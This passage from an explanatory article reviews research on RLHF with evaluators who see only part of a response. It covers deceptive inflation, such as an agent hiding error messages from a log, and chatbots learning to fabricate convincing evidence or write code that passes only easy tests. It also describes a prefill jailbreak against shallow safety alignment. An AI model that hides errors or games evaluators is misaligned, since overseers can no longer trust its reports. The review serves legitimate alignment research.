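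| Weight on the ending | Units spent on the opening | Units spent on the ending | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.47 |
| 0.8 | 6.1 | 3.9 | 4.44 |
| 0.5 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 4.24 |
| 0.22 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 3.77 |

A weight of 0.22 matches the earlier example in which 30 per cent of annotators reach a late error. The best division for that reward model scores 19 per cent higher than an even split but is 16 per cent worse for the user. A weight of 0.8 does almost no harm, but this depends on the first units helping most. If every unit helped equally, all ten would go to the opening at any weight below 1. The example also assumes that improving one part takes units from the other, but a chatbot that learns some chemistry may improve both.

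### When evaluators see only part of what a model does

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes RLHF when evaluators have incomplete information. In one example, an AI agent installs software and the evaluator sees only a log, from which the agent can hide error messages. If the evaluator takes a missing message as a good sign, RLHF teaches the agent to hide errors.

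Let G be the true value of everything the model did. The evaluator sees part of it, guesses the rest, and arrives at an estimate, G_obs. With unlimited comparisons, ordinary RLHF learns G_obs instead of G, and so does DPO. The evaluator can be wrong in two directions:

overestimate = max(0, G_obs − G)

underestimate = max(0, G − G_obs)

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a model with the one that is truly best, and neither definition requires the model to intend anything. In deceptive inflation, the model looks better to evaluators than the best model does, and they overestimate its value by more on average. In overjustification, evaluators underestimate the model's value by less on average, but its true value is lower because it has given up something useful to look good.

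Both can happen with the kettle question. In the table, a good response is worth 10 and a dangerous ending takes off 8. The trusting and sceptical annotators read only the opening. The trusting one assumes the ending is fine, while the sceptical one thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it is dangerous.

| Annotator | Response | True value | Annotator's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | Good throughout | 10 | 10 |
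| Trusting | More polished opening (worth 1 extra), dangerous ending | 3 | 11 |
| Sceptical | Good throughout | 10 | 6 |
| Sceptical | Good throughout, after a long preface about safety (costs 1) | 9 | 9 |

The trusting annotator rewards deceptive inflation, while the sceptical one rewards overjustification. The preface wastes the user's time, but it convinces the sceptical annotator that the ending is safe.

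Lang and colleagues prove that if RLHF favours a model that isn't truly best over one that is, the favoured model must show at least one of these failures. The theorem doesn't establish how serious the failure will be. The comparison is with the best possible model, so the trained model could still be much better than it was before training.

Some of the theory's assumptions fit an annotator who could have read the whole response but didn't. Such an annotator has to guess what the ending is like, and the theory allows any guess. They also don't know the habits of the model that wrote the response. But the theorem requires that the same behaviour always produces the same observation, whereas some annotators finish a response and others don't, and where they stop may depend on the other response in the pair. The theory also assumes a single evaluator with fixed values and a reward model that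 matches the labels exactly, which real ones often don't. The general argument can still hold despite these differences, since labels from a mixture of readers still penalise late errors too lightly, but the proof doesn't cover them.

The remedies also differ, because a developer can pay an annotator to read the last paragraph but can't show an evaluator a log that no longer exists. Lang and colleagues mention combining a few expensive judgements based on full information with many cheap ones. They also tested a version of RLHF that accounts for what the evaluator can see. It found the best behaviour in three of four small simulations where ordinary RLHF had failed to find it. To use this version on preference labels, a developer would need to know how much each annotator had read and what they assumed about the rest.

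### Evaluators with three or ten minutes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder for people to spot. In one task, a chatbot based on Llama 2 7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a coding model wrote short programs. For each task, the researchers sampled 250 questions and had people judge the model's output from before and after RLHF, without telling them which was which. The 35 people who judged answers had three minutes for each, and the 10 students who judged programs had ten minutes for each. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

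The researchers used two reward models for the questions. The task-specific one learned from people's evaluations of similar arguments, and the general one learned from votes on Chatbot Arena. For programs, the reward depended only on whether the code passed the two easiest tests.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
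| Wrong judgements, before and after RLHF | 42.9 and 58.5 per cent | 40.8 and 48.2 per cent | 31.3 and 45.7 per cent |
| Wrong outputs approved, before and after RLHF | 41.0 and 65.1 per cent | 46.7 and 70.2 per cent | 29.6 and 47.9 per cent |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, people did worse than chance. They tried at least as hard, using the full three minutes for both chatbots and spending slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds compared with 540). When Wen and colleagues trained models directly on whether their output was correct, false approvals rose much less, which suggests that the imperfect rewards were responsible.

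The passages for the questions averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words, which take an average reader almost 16 minutes. The time limit was three minutes, enough for that reader to get through 19 per cent. People could search the passage for relevant parts, but they often couldn't check whether an argument represented it fairly. After RLHF, the chatbot made up more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less.

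However, the unread text here was mostly the source rather than the response, as the arguments were short enough to read in full. The evaluators whose labels trained the task-specific reward had no time limit, yet false approvals rose by 24.1 percentage points with that reward, about the same as the 23.5 with the general one. So training with a reward model can make a chatbot mislead hurried people even if the reward model's labels came from people with plenty of time. Wen and colleagues didn't give anyone unlimited time to judge the trained chatbot, so it is unclear how many of the wrong answers a full reading would have exposed.

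The programs are a closer parallel to unread endings. Students in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and the reward also checked only two easy cases. After RLHF, some wrong programs passed every test the students wrote but failed on cases the students hadn't tried. The code was also harder to read, with fewer separate functions, so students relied more on their tests.

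### What the re-analysis changes

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, re-examined the original paper's code and found that neither the chatbot nor the reward model had enough information to do the question task properly. A limit of 482 tokens cut off most of each passage during training. According to GPT-4o, the remaining text was too short to settle the answer in 86 to 88 per cent of cases. The reward model was given the question, the two answers and the argument but none of the passage, so it could only reward arguments that sounded right.

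Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 and had the chatbot reason before answering. The chatbot's accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas it had stayed close to 50 in the original experiment. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Missing text therefore explains most of the failure to improve, but probably not all of the original result.

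They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or retest the task-specific reward. For the programs, they found that a token limit had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and that solutions were limited to 384 tokens. The limit on solutions may have encouraged the dense code that students found hard to read.

*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They said they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check long articles, and that cutting off long inputs is common in practice. If so, the experiment simulates an extreme case in which evaluators read none of the source. It is still good evidence that people with three minutes will approve wrong answers that come with well-made arguments, but it is weak evidence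 that ordinary RLHF produces such answers, and even weaker evidence that it does so because evaluators skim endings.

The corrected run is mildly reassuring because training on its reward model's scores still made the chatbot much more accurate, although that reward model also learned from human preferences, presumably including some careless ones. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

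### Do responses get worse towards the end?

If annotators' skimming affected how chatbots write endings, the last part of a long response should be worse than the first. It often is, at least for some models and tasks. For *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) had four chatbots summarise long documents, divided each summary into fifths, and used software to score how well the document supported the claims in each fifth. The table averages their published scores for long summaries of Wikipedia articles over eight document lengths, on a scale from 0 to 100.

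| | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.5 | 71.4 | 69.4 | 67.1 | 62.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 79.5 | 82.4 | 84.4 | 84.1 | 82.1 |

Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini also got worse towards the end, so Mistral was the exception. Summaries written by people dipped in the middle and then recovered, which suggests that the decline isn't just a feature of summaries. Yang, Yoon and colleagues found that in most of the models, attention shifted from the document to the model's own text as summaries got longer, but it changed much less in Mistral.

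The study didn't compare any model before and after preference training, so the results can't show whether preference labels contributed to the weaker endings. The closest comparison is between the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B and LongWriter, a version with extra training on long texts, followed by DPO. The last fifth of LongWriter's responses scored 6.5 points below the average of the first four fifths, while the gap for the ordinary model was 10.3. At least in this case, more preference training didn't make the ending relatively worse, although the long training texts may explain the smaller gap.

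A simpler explanation for some declines in accuracy is that the model runs out of reliable facts. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had GPT-4o write short biographies. In the first sentence, 97.1 per cent of the facts were correct, compared with 90.8 per cent in the rest. Biographies tend to begin with easy facts, such as the person's job and date of birth. When the researchers put errors into the first sentence, the later sentences were no less accurate. Writing about a different topic first made almost no difference either. But accuracy was 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points lower when the model wrote 400 words on one part of someone's life than when it wrote 200 words on each of two parts.

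Early errors do spread in other tasks. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on tasks with a single correct answer, such as multiplying matrices. The models were more accurate early in their answers than late. In one task, the models had to replace each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner. The researchers changed some of a model's earlier letters and had it continue. Errors anywhere in the earlier text made the next letter more likely to be wrong. Accuracy also fell with length itself, but 95 per cent of that drop came within roughly the first 67 letters.

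The two studies probably disagree because their tasks differ. A wrong birthday is unlikely to make a model get a film title wrong, but a string of wrong letters may set a pattern that the model continues. Either way, accuracy can fall towards the end of a response for reasons unrelated to what annotators read.

A common argument about accumulating errors predicts that longer responses contain more errors because they contain more words, but it doesn't predict that their endings are worse. If each token has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, a 100-token response is completely correct only 37 per cent of the time, yet its last token is as likely to be right as its first. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that long responses are more reliable than this calculation suggests, because most of the risk lies in a small number of key tokens. *Lost in Stories* (2026) found that the number of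 contradictions in AI-written stories grew roughly in proportion to length. That implies a steady error rate, which is better than it sounds because later sentences have more earlier ones to contradict.

Preference labels could still make endings worse indirectly. RLHF often makes responses longer, and a chatbot that states its most reliable facts first will end a longer response with its least reliable claims. Annotators who skip the ending are unlikely to penalise those claims. But the Skywork reward model in *Long-form RewardBench* was best at catching errors near the end, so training on its scores might improve endings.

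Researchers could separate these possibilities by scoring each fifth of a chatbot's responses before and after preference training, using the same questions and required length. If the last fifth scored lower than the rest only after training, preference training would be a likely cause. They could then train a chatbot on each of the two reward models from the ending-swap experiment to test whether annotators' reading made the difference.

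### Safety training and the first few words

Safety training can have most of its effect on the start of a response. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared chat models with versions without safety training. When fed harmful answers, the two versions differed much more in their predictions over the first few tokens than later on.

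Starting the answer with a refusal was enough to make even models without safety training look safe. The base Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of harmful requests, but only 2.1 per cent when the researchers started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". Conversely, when they started a safety-trained model's answer with the first few words of a harmful one, the rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50 per cent.

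Qi, Panda and colleagues have a better explanation for this than annotators reading only openings. People who write example answers almost never start helping with a harmful request and then refuse halfway through. In RLHF, the model is scored on its own responses, and once it has learned to refuse at the start, it rarely produces a harmful opening that could be penalised. Having annotators read every word would make no difference, because they would hardly ever see such a response. This explanation doesn't apply to ordinary endings, because every response has one and annotators can penalise it if they read that far.

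Changes in training can extend the effect. Qi, Panda and colleagues added examples that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal, which made the models harder to manipulate. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a staged version, measuring how strongly each discouraged the tokens of unsafe responses. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the average was 9.0 with staged training and 3.3 with standard DPO.

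Models may also be able to recognise harmful text late in a response even as they continue writing it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted, partway through harmful responses, the marker that normally opens a chatbot's turn and examined the model's internal activity at that point. The signal that the text was harmful became clearer as the response went on. For this kind of flaw, the problem seems to be less what the model can detect than how its training makes it respond.
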